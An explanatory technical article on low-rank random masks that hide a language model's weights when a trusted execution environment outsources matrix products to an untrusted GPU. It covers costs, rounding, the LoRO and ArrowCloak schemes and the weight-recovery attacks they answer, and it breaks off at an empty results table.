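# Low-rank random masks for confidential matrix multiplication

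## Why weights are masked before a matrix product is outsourced

Low-rank masking lets a neural network run on a fast but untrusted processor without revealing the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The owner of the weights adds a secret random matrix to them, lets the processor multiply with the altered weights, and then subtracts the effect of the secret matrix inside a small protected area of the machine. The secret matrix is low-rank, so the subtraction takes little computation.

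The technique is usually meant for a company that sells a language model but does not control the machine it runs on. The company downloads an openly available model (the public base model), trains it further on private data, and ships the result to a bank, a carmaker or the users of a phone app. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, give the reasons for not running the model on the company's own computers: firms want to keep sensitive documents on their premises, cars and robots cannot wait for a remote server, and phones now have chips fast enough to run models locally. In each case, the weights end up in memory that somebody else can copy. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), who work on phones, name the leakage of proprietary models to end users as the main new risk.

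### A protected area that is slow and small

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read, even with full control of the operating system. Common examples are Intel's SGX and TDX and Arm's TrustZone. A TEE can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software loaded into it, so a remote company can check what is running before sending it any secrets.

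The trusted execution environment (TEE) on a small device has too little memory to hold a whole model. Saini and colleagues list about 128 MB of protected memory for SGX on client machines and 16 to 64 MB for TrustZone, while a single weight matrix of LLaMA-3 8B, a mid-sized open model, takes about 224 MB in the 32-bit integer format that their masking arithmetic needs. Server-grade TEEs such as TDX offer gigabytes, but they are slow because they run on the CPU. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary GPU ran two models of three to four billion parameters 10 to 27 times faster than a TDX environment. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites slowdowns of up to 50 times, and *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues) reports 112 times. These figures come from different hardware and models, so they show only the rough size of the gap.

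The problem largely disappears where the GPU itself can join the protected area. Recent NVIDIA server chips have a confidential mode that isolates their memory from the host and encrypts traffic to and from the chip. *From Models to Services*, a 2026 survey, puts the overhead on the Hopper generation below 7% for most language-model queries. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss on the newer B200 of 1 to 3% in well-configured setups and 30 to 40% with stock software. They measured the slowdown and assumed that the protection works. That assumption deserves some care when the attacker owns the machine, because accounts of the memory differ. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, whereas Batan Arachchige and colleagues mention sources according to which GPU memory stays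 unencrypted.

Cloud customers can already rent machines with trusted GPUs; *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) points to Google Cloud's H100 instances. Phones, cars and most office computers have nothing comparable. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) find that mature support is largely limited to recent NVIDIA server hardware. For phones, Wang, Shi and colleagues propose a different hardware approach, in which the phone's AI chip switches between TrustZone and the ordinary system. Even operators with a trusted GPU may want more capacity than it supplies. *Maverick* (2026) treats trusted computing power as the scarce resource and sends work from a trusted GPU to untrusted ones.

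Everyone else has to split the model between the TEE and an accelerator, a GPU or similar chip outside the TEE whose memory the attacker can read in full. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) sends matrix products to the accelerator and keeps the non-linear steps between them, such as activation functions and normalisation, in the TEE. In VGG16, an image classifier, those steps made up about 1.5% of the computation. For language models, Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute about 66% of the operations to products with weight matrices, about 25% to products inside the attention mechanism (which relates the words of a text to one another and involves no stored weights), and under 8% to everything else.

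Matrix products are outsourced and non-linear functions are not, partly because of the amount of computation involved and partly because a matrix product is linear. Since (W + M)x = Wx + Mx, anyone who knows the mask M can subtract Mx to recover Wx. This does not work for a non-linear function f, because f(x + m) − f(m) does not in general equal f(x). The weight products gain the most from the accelerator, but they also involve the company's secret weights.

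### One layer, step by step

Take a single layer Y = XW. The matrix X holds the input, with one row for each word or word fragment, and W holds the secret weights. Saini and colleagues call the common pattern mask, offload, restore, and for weights it runs as follows:

1. The TEE draws a secret random matrix R, the mask, and releases W + R to the accelerator. These are the exposed weights.
2. The accelerator computes X(W + R), which equals XW + XR, and returns it.
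3. The TEE computes XR, the correction, and subtracts it, which leaves XW.

A small case shows the arithmetic:

```
      W                R               W + R
  3   1   0        1   3  -1        4   4  -1
  3   0   2    +   2   6  -2    =   5   6   0
  0   4   1        2   6  -2        2  10  -1
```

For the input row x = (1, 0, 2), the correct answer is xW = (3, 9, 2). The accelerator returns (8, 24, −3). The TEE computes xR = (5, 15, −5) and subtracts it from the accelerator's result to get (3, 9, 2).

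The columns of the mask R in this example are 1, 3 and −1 times the same column, (1, 2, 2). The rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after discarding, one at a time, each column that can be made by scaling and adding the remaining ones. R therefore has rank 1, while W has rank 3 because none of its columns is a combination of the other two. The column space of a matrix is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding its columns. W's column space is all of three-dimensional space, while R's is only the line through the origin and (1, 2, 2).

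Projection separates a vector into the part that lies in such a space and the part perpendicular to it. The first column of W, (3, 3, 0), is the sum of (1, 2, 2), its projection onto the line, and (2, 1, −2), the perpendicular part left when the column is projected away from the line. Every column of R lies on the line, so projecting it away from the line gives zero.

In general, a low-rank mask is a product AB^T, where A and B have r columns each (the superscript T turns columns into rows) and r is far smaller than the dimension of W. For example, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with r = 2 in BERT-Base, a small language model whose matrices have 768 columns. Every column of the mask lies in the space spanned by the r columns of A, called the mask subspace.

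### What the attacker sees and knows

The attacker is the person or firm that controls the device. Security researchers call this attacker "honest but curious" because the device follows the protocol, so the customer gets correct answers, but its owner records everything outside the TEE. This includes the inputs as released to the accelerator, the products it returns and the exposed weights. If the TEE refreshes the mask, replacing it with a newly drawn one on the same weights, the attacker keeps both versions of the exposed weights.

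The attacker usually also has outside knowledge. Wang, Dong and colleagues assume that the secret model is derived from a public one, because training from scratch costs too much, and that the attacker can identify the public model with known fingerprinting methods and download it. They also assume that the attacker can query the deployed model and collect labelled examples of its task, amounting to less than 1% of the original training set. Zhou and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker. Liu and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who has the public model but cannot query the deployed one and has no task data.

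With these materials the attacker builds a surrogate model, which does the same job as the original but need not match it exactly. In the classification tasks of Zhou and colleagues, an attack succeeds when the surrogate's accuracy comes within five percentage points of the original's. No mask can prevent all copying, since anyone who can query a model can train an imitation on its answers. The accuracy an attacker reaches without using the exposed weights is the black-box baseline. Wang, Dong and colleagues treat it as the best a defender can hope for. A good mask makes the exposed weights worthless, so an attacker who has the device gains little advantage over one who can only query the model remotely.

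This threat model excludes side channels, such as inferring secrets from timing or memory-access patterns, and faults in the TEE itself. This simplifies the mathematics but favors the defender, because an attacker who can read the TEE's memory can also read the mask. Tramèr and Boneh noted several side-channel attacks on SGX in 2018.

### The trouble with a fully random mask

If secrecy were the only concern, the owner would draw every entry of R independently. Over a finite field, where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime, a uniformly random R makes W + R uniformly random too, so W + R carries no information about W. With ordinary decimal numbers, the mask hides W imperfectly, to a degree that depends on the size of the noise, but Zhou and colleagues still describe such a mask as strongly secure.

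Masking the weights W with a fully random matrix R has been called "self-defeating". To remove the mask from the outsourced result, the trusted execution environment (TEE) must compute XR. R has the same shape as W and no structure to exploit, so this takes as much work as computing XW. A TEE that can do that much work could run the layer itself without releasing anything.

The TEE cannot outsource the computation of XR to the accelerator, because doing so would reveal R, and the attacker could then subtract it from the masked weights. Storing the masks is also a problem. Xiong and colleagues estimate that a model with seven billion parameters needs several gigabytes of masks, while they put secure memory at typically 128 MB. Regenerating R from a short random seed would save memory, but the TEE would still have to compute XR.

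*Slalom* avoids the dilemma because it masks the user's input x rather than the weights W, which the machine's operator already knows. Before any query arrives, the TEE draws a random vector m and computes mW. When x comes in, it sends x + m to the accelerator, receives xW + mW, and subtracts the stored mW. At run time, the TEE therefore performs only one vector addition and one vector subtraction. It can compute mW ahead of time only because the weights are fixed and known in advance. Each mask can be used only once, since two inputs under the same mask would reveal their difference. Batan Arachchige and colleagues therefore fill a "noise bank" with pairs of masks and corrections and use one pair per call.

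Saini and colleagues ran a masked LLaMA-3 8B on a 128-token prompt. The first output took 187 seconds when the TEE computed the correction for each fresh input mask during the run. Mixing the masks from a small stored set with precomputed corrections cut this to 3.61 seconds, but the masks were then no longer independent.

Masks on weights do not allow this manoeuvre. Their correction is XR, and X is the customer's next question. The difference survives even when a system masks both sides, as it generally must: an attacker who could read the plain inputs of successive layers might fit the weights between them from enough examples, whatever the mask on W. Wang, Dong and colleagues take protection of the inputs over from earlier work. With a mask M on the inputs, the accelerator returns

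(X + M)(W + R) = XW + XR + M(W + R).

The TEE knows M, W and R beforehand and can prepare the last term offline. XR still has to wait for X.

### Cheaper disguises

Designers therefore looked for transformations that the TEE can undo with little computation. A *permutation* puts the columns of W into a secret order, and the TEE moves the columns of the result back. *Scaling* multiplies each column by a secret non-zero number, and the TEE divides the matching column of the result by it. A *sparse mask* adds secret numbers to a small fraction of the entries of W, so the TEE only has to correct for those entries.

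Permutation, column scaling and sparse masks all leave much of the weight matrix W exposed. A permuted matrix still contains every original number, a scaled column keeps the ratios between its entries, and a sparse mask leaves most entries unchanged. This is a serious leak when the base model is public, because fine-tuning changes the columns of a weight matrix only slightly. Wang, Dong and colleagues compared the directions of the exposed columns with those of the public columns, used the closest matches to undo the secret permutation, and then fitted the column lengths with a little task data. Their attack broke all five lightweight schemes they tested.

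A low-rank mask seemed to offer what the other disguises lacked. It can change every entry of W, as in the small example, and turn the columns away from the directions of their public counterparts, yet the TEE can correct for it with little computation. To compute xR in the example, the TEE takes the dot product of x and (1, 2, 2), which is 5, and multiplies it by 1, 3 and −1, instead of multiplying by all nine entries of R. Two schemes from 2025 use this shortcut: LoRO, by Xiong and colleagues, and ArrowCloak, which Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed as the remedy for their own attack.

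## How a low-rank mask is added and removed, and what it costs

LoRO and ArrowCloak choose their masks differently, but the trusted execution environment (TEE) adds and removes a low-rank mask in the same way in both. Suppose the weight matrix W has d rows and n columns, and the input X has m rows of d numbers each. The TEE picks a rank r far below d and n, and then works through six steps:

1. Draw a secret random matrix A with d rows and r columns, and another, B, with n rows and r columns.
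2. Compute AB^T, add it to W, and release W + AB^T to the accelerator.
3. Receive X(W + AB^T) from the accelerator.
4. Compute XA, which has m rows but only r columns.
5. Multiply XA by B^T. The result, (XA)B^T, is the correction.
6. Subtract the correction from the accelerator's result, which leaves XW.

The TEE draws and adds the mask once and repeats steps 3 to 6 for every input.

The TEE computes the mask's contribution as (XA)B^T, which reduces each input row to r numbers and then expands those r numbers to n, without building the full mask AB^T. Matrix multiplication is associative, so X(AB^T) gives the same matrix, but it takes much more work because the TEE has to build the full mask and then multiply X by it, which is the large product it was meant to avoid.

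### Counting multiplications

For a single input row x, computing xA takes dr multiplications, because each of the r results is a sum of d products. Multiplying those results by B^T takes another rn. The correction therefore takes r(d + n) multiplications per input row, while computing xW directly takes dn.

For a matrix with d = n = 4,096, a common size in models with several billion parameters, and a mask of rank 8, the correction takes the TEE 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 multiplications per row. That is 1/256 of the 4,096², or about 16.8 million, that the layer itself takes. If the TEE built the full mask first, it would need 134 million multiplications to build it and another 16.8 million to apply it, about 2,300 times as many in total.

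A low-rank mask saves less computation as its rank grows. The correction takes as much computation as the layer when r(d + n) = dn, or r = dn/(d + n). For a square matrix, this break-even rank is n/2, or 2,048 in the example, and a full-rank mask written as a product of two factors would require the TEE to do twice as much computation as the layer.

Real models mix matrices of different shapes. BERT-Base has twelve blocks, each with four weight matrices of 768 by 768 and two that connect a width of 768 with a width of 3,072. For one input row, the six matrices of a block take 12 × 768² multiplications. Their input and output widths add up to 18 × 768, so the corrections take 18 × 768 × r. The ratio of the two is

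18r / (12 × 768) = r/512.

Liu and colleagues report the same ratio for all 72 matrices together. At rank 1, the corrections take 0.20% of the arithmetic that the TEE would need to compute the products itself. At rank 512, the highest they tried as a defence against their own attack, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the accelerator. The square matrices reach that point at rank 384 and the rectangular ones at about rank 614. These are operation counts, and Liu and colleagues point out that the actual delay depends on the hardware and the implementation.

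### Refreshing the mask, storing the factors and moving the data

Building a mask takes rdn multiplications, as many as running r input rows through the whole layer. Zhou and colleagues report that a refresh takes O(n²) operations for square matrices, so the work grows with the square of the width when the rank stays fixed. In the 4,096-wide example, a refresh takes 134 million multiplications and the mask then saves about 16.7 million on each row, so from the ninth row onwards the TEE has done less work than if it had run the layer itself. A prompt of a few hundred word fragments has far more rows than that, but a model usually processes one new row at a time while writing its answer. If the TEE refreshed the mask for every generated word fragment, it would do about eight times the work of running the layer itself. In the systems that Zhou and colleagues describe, the TEE refreshes its secrets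 only every few rounds.

A refresh also requires sending the accelerator a complete new matrix. In 32-bit numbers, the 4,096-wide matrix takes up 67 MB, and the weights of a model with seven billion parameters take up 28 GB.

The TEE needs much less storage. The factors A and B contain r(d + n) numbers, which take 0.26 MB in the example, compared with 67 MB for a fully random mask. But a model with seven billion parameters would fill about 417 matrices of this size, and their rank-8 factors would take about 109 MB, close to the 128 MB limit that Xiong and colleagues give. A TEE that runs out of secure memory must keep swapping data in and out, and Xiong and colleagues attribute a hundredfold slowdown to this. LoRO avoids the swapping by building the masks of all layers from a few shared factors, which reduces the memory needed to tens of megabytes.

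Finally, the TEE has to send out d numbers and receive n back for each input row, whatever the rank of the mask. The correction takes r(d + n) multiplications, so the TEE performs only r multiplications for each number that crosses the boundary. At rank 1 or 8, moving the numbers can therefore easily take longer than computing with them.

### Measured times

Zhou and colleagues built a prototype with a TEE and a GPU and timed each phase. The trusted part was a Python program that exchanged data with the GPU process through sockets. It ran inside Occlum, software that lets ordinary programs run in an SGX enclave. They ran a 768 by 768 layer of BERT-Base on an input of 768 rows and averaged ten runs. The table lists the times in milliseconds for low-rank masks and three other disguises.

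| Disguise | Preparing the weights (TEE) | Product (GPU) | Recovering the result (TEE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank mask, r = 1 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 3.05 |
| Low-rank mask, r = 2 | 1.04 | 0.26 | 5.93 |
| Low-rank mask, r = 4 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 9.51 |
| Sparse mask | 1.01 | 0.24 | 7.43 |
| Column scaling | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Column permutation | 3.96 | 0.23 | 4.12 |

At rank 1, the GPU performed 384 times as many multiplications to compute the product as the TEE did to correct it, yet the GPU finished in a twelfth of the time.

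The multiplications explain only part of the delay. Putting permuted columns back in order involves no arithmetic, yet it took the TEE 4.12 ms, longer than the rank-1 correction. Much of the time apparently goes into reading and writing the 590,000 entries of the result, and some probably goes into the overhead of running Python in an enclave. Quadrupling the rank also made the correction take only 3.1 times as long. Preparing the weights took about 1 ms at every rank, so the extra multiplications for a higher-rank mask hardly mattered at this size.

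To judge whether offloading was worthwhile, one has to compare recovery and transfer with the time the TEE would need for the whole layer, rather than with the GPU's time. At the speed of the rank-4 correction, the full product would take the TEE about 0.9 seconds. This estimate is probably too high, since processors run large matrix products more efficiently than thin ones, but it leaves a wide margin over the 9.51 ms that the correction takes. Xiong and colleagues measured complete models and reported a relative latency of 1.49 for LoRO, compared with 112 for running everything in the TEE.

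ArrowCloak combines a rank-1 mask with a secret scaling and a secret permutation of the columns, so the TEE has more to undo. The TEE puts the columns back in order, adjusts for the scaling, and then subtracts (Xv)q^T, where X is the input, v is a single secret column and q is a list of coefficients. Computing Xv is the only step in which the TEE multiplies the input by part of the mask. In the single-layer timings, a rank-1 correction, a scaling and a permutation add up to about 8 ms, and the rank-1 correction accounts for less than half of that.

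For a complete BERT-Base block under ArrowCloak, Zhou and colleagues measured 923 ms in total:

| Phase | Self-attention (ms) | Feed-forward (ms) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the masked matrices (TEE) | 24.15 | 42.36 | 7% |
| Products (GPU) | 5.54 | 0.60 | under 1% |
| Transfer between TEE and GPU | 250.99 | 138.63 | 42% |
| Recovering the results (TEE) | 313.92 | 146.63 | 50% |

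Transfer and recovery together take 92% of the time, so a faster GPU would save very little. The self-attention part took longer than the feed-forward part, although its weight matrices are only half as large in total. This is probably because attention also involves products between pairs of word fragments. Systems of this kind compute those products on the GPU too, so their inputs and results also have to cross the boundary.

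The exact shares depend heavily on the prototype, which moves large matrices over sockets, a slow method. Twelve such blocks would take about eleven seconds, far too slow for a product. The timings also fluctuate. Zhou and colleagues timed a variant that adds a sparse mask to ArrowCloak's three transformations. The extra step should make it slightly slower, but it finished sooner, in 856 ms, because its transfers happened to take 69 ms less, even though both variants move matrices of the same size. A difference this small is therefore weak evidence that one scheme is faster than another.

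### Masking both matrices

So far the low-rank mask has covered only the weights. Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson (2026), in *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication*, apply one to each of the two matrices in a product. Their setting is more general than a neural network. A user has two secret matrices, X and W, and wants a single untrusted server to multiply them. The user's own computer takes the place of the TEE. The protocol masks X with a low-rank matrix CD^T and W with AB^T:

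1. Before the computation, the user draws the four factors A, B, C and D, each with r columns, and computes both masks and their product P = (CD^T)(AB^T).
2. The user sends X + CD^T and W + AB^T to the server.
3. The server multiplies them and returns the result Z.
4. The user recovers the answer as XW = Z − (XA)B^T − C(D^T W) − P.

The last line follows from multiplying out the server's result:

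Z = (X + CD^T)(W + AB^T) = XW + XAB^T + CD^T W + P.

The user subtracts every term except XW, again multiplying in an order that keeps each intermediate result thin. If X and W are n by n, the four products XA, (XA)B^T, D^T W and C(D^T W) take n²r scalar multiplications each, so recovery takes 4n²r. The server computes one matrix product, which takes n³ by the standard method. The two counts are equal at r = n/4, half the break-even rank when only the weights had a mask.

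Cohen and colleagues count the preparation separately. Computing the two masks takes 2n²r multiplications, and computing P takes n²r + 2nr². The user has to repeat this work for each matrix multiplication because the protocol requires fresh masks. With n = 4,096 and r = 8, recovery takes about 537 million multiplications, 1/128 of the 68.7 billion that the user would need without the server. Preparation raises the total to 940 million, or about 1/73.

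A TEE that runs a neural network can prepare C(D^T W) and P before the input arrives. It then only has to compute (XA)B^T, which takes 2n²r multiplications, the same number as when only the weights are masked.

The protocol does not check the server's result and assumes that it is correct. Cohen and colleagues' main results, which hold for matrices over a finite field, concern how much the server can still infer from what it receives.

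### Rounding

The choice between a finite field and ordinary decimal numbers also affects the result's accuracy. In a finite field, where integers wrap around at a prime, addition and multiplication never round, so the mask cancels completely, however large it is.

Neural networks use decimal numbers, so an owner who wants the mask to cancel exactly must first convert the weights and inputs to integers. The prime must be large enough that the true result does not wrap around. If weights and inputs are integers between −127 and 127 and d = 4,096, an entry of XW can reach 66 million in either direction, so the prime has to exceed 132 million. The unmasked numbers fit into 8 bits each, but masking spreads them over the whole range up to the prime. They then need 27 bits, so the accelerator can no longer use its fast 8-bit arithmetic. Converting to integers also reduces accuracy somewhat, but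 that loss occurs before the mask is added.

With floating-point numbers, masking loses precision because each number keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose the machine keeps four significant digits, a weight is 0.01234 and its mask is 56.78. The exact sum is 56.79234, but the machine stores 56.79. Subtracting the mask gives 0.01, so three of the weight's four digits are lost. Numerical analysts call this cancellation error.

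For a whole layer, the accelerator holds W + AB^T + E, where E contains the rounding errors. After the TEE subtracts the correction, XW + XE remains. Removing XE would take the TEE a lot of computation, because E has no low-rank structure. In effect, the customer gets the output of a model with less precise weights. A mask 100 times as large as the weights removes about two decimal digits of precision, or six to seven bits. The accelerator and the TEE also round when they sum products, and those errors grow with the size of the mask too.

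Liu and colleagues measured the components of ArrowCloak's masks in order to explain why their attack works, and their figures allow an estimate of the loss. In BERT-Base, the squared length of the secret column v is typically 8.86 times the number of columns in the matrix. The coefficients in q have a variance of about 10, and the squared length of a scaled weight column averages 3.19. For a matrix with 768 columns, the mask on a typical column is then at least

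√(10 × 8.86 × 768 / 3.19) ≈ 146

times as long as the scaled weights underneath. Their figures for GPT-2 and for ViT, an image classifier, lead to almost the same ratio. It corresponds to a loss of about seven binary digits.

Whether this loss matters depends on the number format. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers keep 24 binary digits, so about 17 would remain, which is more than many models use in normal operation. The common 16-bit format keeps 11 digits, so about four would remain. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for language models, keeps eight, so only about one would remain. ArrowCloak with masks of this size therefore needs 32-bit arithmetic on the accelerator, which takes twice the memory and data traffic of a 16-bit model.

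Few papers measure the rounding error directly. Xiong and colleagues report that LoRO causes no loss of accuracy, which suggests that its rounding errors are too small to change many answers, but the recovered products are not necessarily exact. Zhou and colleagues prove algebraically that recovery is exact and measure how long it takes, but they do not measure its rounding error.

*Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021) describes DarKnight, a related scheme that hides training data from GPUs by sending them random mixtures of several inputs and a noise vector. Undoing the mixture can magnify rounding errors by up to the condition number of the matrix of mixing coefficients, so DarKnight favours matrices with a condition number close to one. The comparable choice for an additive mask is its size. A smaller mask would preserve more digits of the weights, but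 it would also leave the exposed columns closer to their counterparts in the public base model.

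## Published schemes that use low-rank masks

Low-rank masks were used in cloud computing before LoRO and ArrowCloak applied them to language models. In the cloud setting, a client with a weak computer wants a server to multiply two large matrices without learning their contents. *An Efficient Matrix Multiplication with Enhanced Privacy Protection in Cloud Computing* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reviews several such protocols. Lei and colleagues disguised each matrix by reordering its rows and columns and multiplying them by secret non-zero numbers. This takes the client little work, but zeros stay zeros, so the server can count how many are in the client's data. Fu and colleagues hid the zeros by adding a mask made by multiplying a small matrix by its own transpose. If the small matrix has n rows and r columns, the product is an n by n matrix of rank at most r, which is a low-rank mask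 with A = B. Kumar and colleagues then permuted the masked matrix as well, a combination that resembles ArrowCloak.

The protocols protect data such as traffic records and genomes, for which an attacker usually has no close public copy. For a fine-tuned language model, the public base model is a close copy, and both 2025 schemes were developed in response to attacks that exploit it.

### LoRO and the statistics of the weights

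Xiong and colleagues presented LoRO (low-rank obfuscation) at NeurIPS 2025. They first attacked the lighter obfuscation schemes with a method they call Model Stealing with Prior. The prior is the public base model, whose weight statistics still resemble those of the fine-tuned model. The attacker uses this resemblance to work out the secret transformation.

The authors' conference slides outline a different procedure for each disguise:

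- *Scaling:* Multiplying the weights by a secret number μ multiplies their variance by μ². The attacker compares the variance of the exposed weights with that of the public weights and takes the square root of the ratio. If the exposed variance is nine times the public one, μ is about 3, apart from its sign.
- *Permutation:* The attacker tabulates how similar each disguised output is to each output of the public model. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which gives the secret order.
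- *Sparse masks:* The attacker runs a small dataset through the exposed model and computes the gradients, which measure how much each weight contributes to the model's errors. Altered entries stand out as anomalies, and the attacker retrains only those.

The attacker then fine-tunes the whole partly recovered model on a small dataset.

Xiong and colleagues concluded that the mask should be dense, meaning that it changes every entry. They consider a dense mask secure against this attack because it completely obscures the distribution of the parameters. The variance of the exposed weights then depends on both the mask and the weights, and no unchanged entries remain for comparison. LoRO combines a low-rank mask with reused factors to avoid the computation and memory that a fully random mask would need.

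In the scheme by Xiong and colleagues, a mask of rank r reduces the TEE's computation for a square matrix of width n by a factor of n/(2r), so doubling the width only doubles the saving. They write that the mask reduces the computation "by an exponential amount", which may refer to the exponent of n falling from 2 to 1 when the rank is fixed.

### Reusing factors across layers

LoRO builds its masks from a few shared factors, which Xiong and colleagues call "cornerstone factors". This reduces the secure memory needed from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. In a simplified version, a TEE that stores 21 versions of A and 21 versions of B can pair them freely to form 441 different masks, enough for all 417 matrices in the earlier example of a model with seven billion parameters. At rank 8, the 42 factors take up about 5.5 MB in 32-bit numbers, compared with 109 MB if each matrix had its own pair.

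The example also suggests that factor reuse accounts for only part of the reported saving, unless LoRO's rank is high. Separate factors for all 417 matrices would take up a gigabyte only at ranks above 70. At lower ranks, storing thin factors instead of full masks is enough to reduce storage to megabytes, and reuse reduces it further.

Reuse means the masks are no longer independent. In the simple version, layers that share a factor A also share a mask subspace, so an attacker can learn something about one layer's mask from another's. Saini and colleagues describe the wider practice of relying on a precomputed, static set of secrets as a mainstream design pattern and a "critical compromise".

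Zhou and colleagues classify LoRO as dynamic, meaning that the TEE also refreshes its masks. Refreshing is usually meant to stop an attacker from accumulating observations under one fixed key.

### LoRO's reported results

Xiong and colleagues compared the accuracy of stolen models with the black-box baseline. Accuracy was 0.94 times the baseline for LoRO and 3.37 times for the best earlier scheme. An attacker who used LoRO's exposed weights therefore did slightly worse than one who ignored them. This can happen because badly distorted weights are a worse starting point for training than the public model.

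The figure of 3.37 depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the leak. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a surrogate can reach 3.37 times the baseline only on a task where the baseline is below 30%. In Wang, Dong and colleagues' ArrowCloak experiments, the baseline averaged about 55%, and even completely unprotected weights gave the attacker only 1.70 times the baseline accuracy. The ratios from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

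LoRO runs about 75 times faster than a model kept entirely in the TEE, based on the relative latencies given earlier (1.49 against 112). Xiong and colleagues tested it on Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone. It needs no retraining and no change to the model's architecture, so a company can apply it to a finished model.

The security result is narrower than the performance result. Model Stealing with Prior estimates scaling factors, matches permuted outputs and locates sparse changes, but it does not search for a low-rank mask. The figure of 0.94 is therefore evidence only that LoRO resists an attack designed for other disguises.

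### ArrowMatch and the directions of the columns

Wang, Dong and colleagues published *Game of Arrows* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Like Xiong and colleagues, they started from the similarity between a fine-tuned model and its public base, but they described it geometrically, treating each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. The column-matching attack described earlier, which they call ArrowMatch, relies on the direction.

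Wang, Dong and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning turns each column, using the cosine distance between its directions before and after training. This distance is one minus the cosine of the angle, so it is 0 for parallel columns and 1 for perpendicular ones. On average, a fine-tuned column was at a distance of 0.0006 (about 2°) from its public counterpart. The second-closest public column was at 0.80 (about 78°), and a randomly chosen one was almost perpendicular. The researchers' explanation is that a fine-tuned model has to keep the general abilities of its base, so training cannot move the weights far.

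Scaling and permuting the columns does not change their directions, so ArrowMatch finds where each exposed column belongs by matching it to the public column closest in direction. It then rescales each exposed column to the length of its public match. Training on task data then corrects the remaining errors in length.

Wang, Dong and colleagues ran ArrowMatch against the five schemes on two sizes of GPT-2, BERT-Base and ViT. The matching recovered at least 99.98% of the column positions. The surrogates averaged 1.67 times the black-box baseline, close to the 1.70 times an attacker would get from unprotected weights.

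SOTER and TSQP resisted ArrowMatch slightly better than the other schemes. SOTER keeps a fifth of the weights inside the TEE, which requires more computation there, and TSQP trains the model to be less similar to its public base. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ArrowMatch reached 73.3% accuracy against GPT-2 protected by TSQP, compared with 81.2% for unprotected weights. TSQP cannot make the model much less similar to its base without reducing the model's accuracy.

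These schemes had looked secure because earlier researchers tested them with a cruder attack, which used the exposed weights as the starting point for training. Wang, Dong and colleagues repeated that test and got only 0.64 times the black-box baseline, close to random guessing. The exposed weights were unusable without further processing, but comparing directions was enough to restore them.

### How ArrowCloak turns the columns

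Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that designers of lightweight schemes had left the columns' directions unchanged because a TEE generally has to do a matrix multiplication to undo a change in them. ArrowCloak changes the directions by adding multiples of a single vector to the columns, so the TEE only has to multiply the input by that vector.

For a weight matrix W with columns w₁, …, wₙ, the model owner or the TEE proceeds as follows:

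1. Draw secret coefficients k₁, …, kₙ and form the shared vector v = k₁w₁ + … + kₙwₙ.
2. For each column, draw a non-zero scale pᵢ and a coefficient qᵢ, and replace wᵢ with pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.
3. Shuffle the columns with a secret permutation Π and release the result to the accelerator.

Let D be the diagonal matrix of the scales, and q the column of coefficients q₁, …, qₙ. The exposed weights are then

W′ = (WD + vq^T)Π.

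The mask is vq^T, the product of one column and one row. Each of its columns is a multiple of v, so its rank is one. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues write the mask this way, while Wang, Dong and colleagues write it as a matrix of n copies of v, multiplied on the right by a diagonal matrix that scales each copy. Scaling and shuffling the columns does not raise the rank, because every column is still a multiple of v.

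When the accelerator returns Y′ = XW′, the TEE recovers the layer's output as

XW = (Y′Π⁻¹ − (Xv)q^T)D⁻¹.

The three-by-three matrix from the earlier example shows each step. Let k = (1, 0, 1), so v is the sum of the first and third columns of W, (3, 5, 1). With scales p = (2, 1, 3) and coefficients q = (1, 2, 2), the matrix changes as follows, with the third column moving to the front in the last step:

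```
      W             WD + vq^T          exposed W'
  3   1   0         9   7   6          6   9   7
  3   0   2   ->   11  10  16   ->    16  11  10
  0   4   1         1   6   5          5   1   6
```

For the input x = (1, 0, 2), the accelerator returns (16, 11, 19), which the TEE reorders to (11, 19, 16). The TEE computes xv = 5, multiplies it by the coefficients to get (5, 10, 10), and subtracts, which leaves (6, 9, 6). Dividing by the scales 2, 1 and 3 gives the correct answer, (3, 9, 2).

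The second column of W was (1, 0, 4), and the accelerator now holds (7, 10, 6), which points about 56° away from the original. ArrowMatch depends on the angle between an exposed column and its public counterpart being only a few degrees, so the closest match is no longer reliable.

ArrowCloak needs little secure memory even without sharing factors between layers. To recover a layer's output, the TEE needs v, the scales, the coefficients and the permutation. For a 4,096-wide matrix, these are four lists of 4,096 numbers, or about 66 KB in total. The 417 matrices of the seven-billion-parameter example would need about 27 MB. Wang, Dong and colleagues propose updating the secrets periodically.

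Besides protecting the weights, the complete system hides the inputs with a one-time pad, a fresh random mask for each use, and checks the accelerator's work with Freivalds' algorithm. This algorithm checks whether Y′ = XW′ by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results, which takes much less computation than repeating the full product. ArrowCloak can also mask the matrix products inside the attention mechanism.

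### ArrowCloak's reported results

Wang, Dong and colleagues ran ArrowMatch against their own scheme on the same models and tasks. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy on five of the twelve model-task combinations. It includes TransLinkGuard, which only permutes the columns, for comparison.

| Model and task | Black-box baseline | ArrowMatch against ArrowCloak | ArrowMatch against TransLinkGuard | Unprotected weights |
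|---|---|---|---|---|
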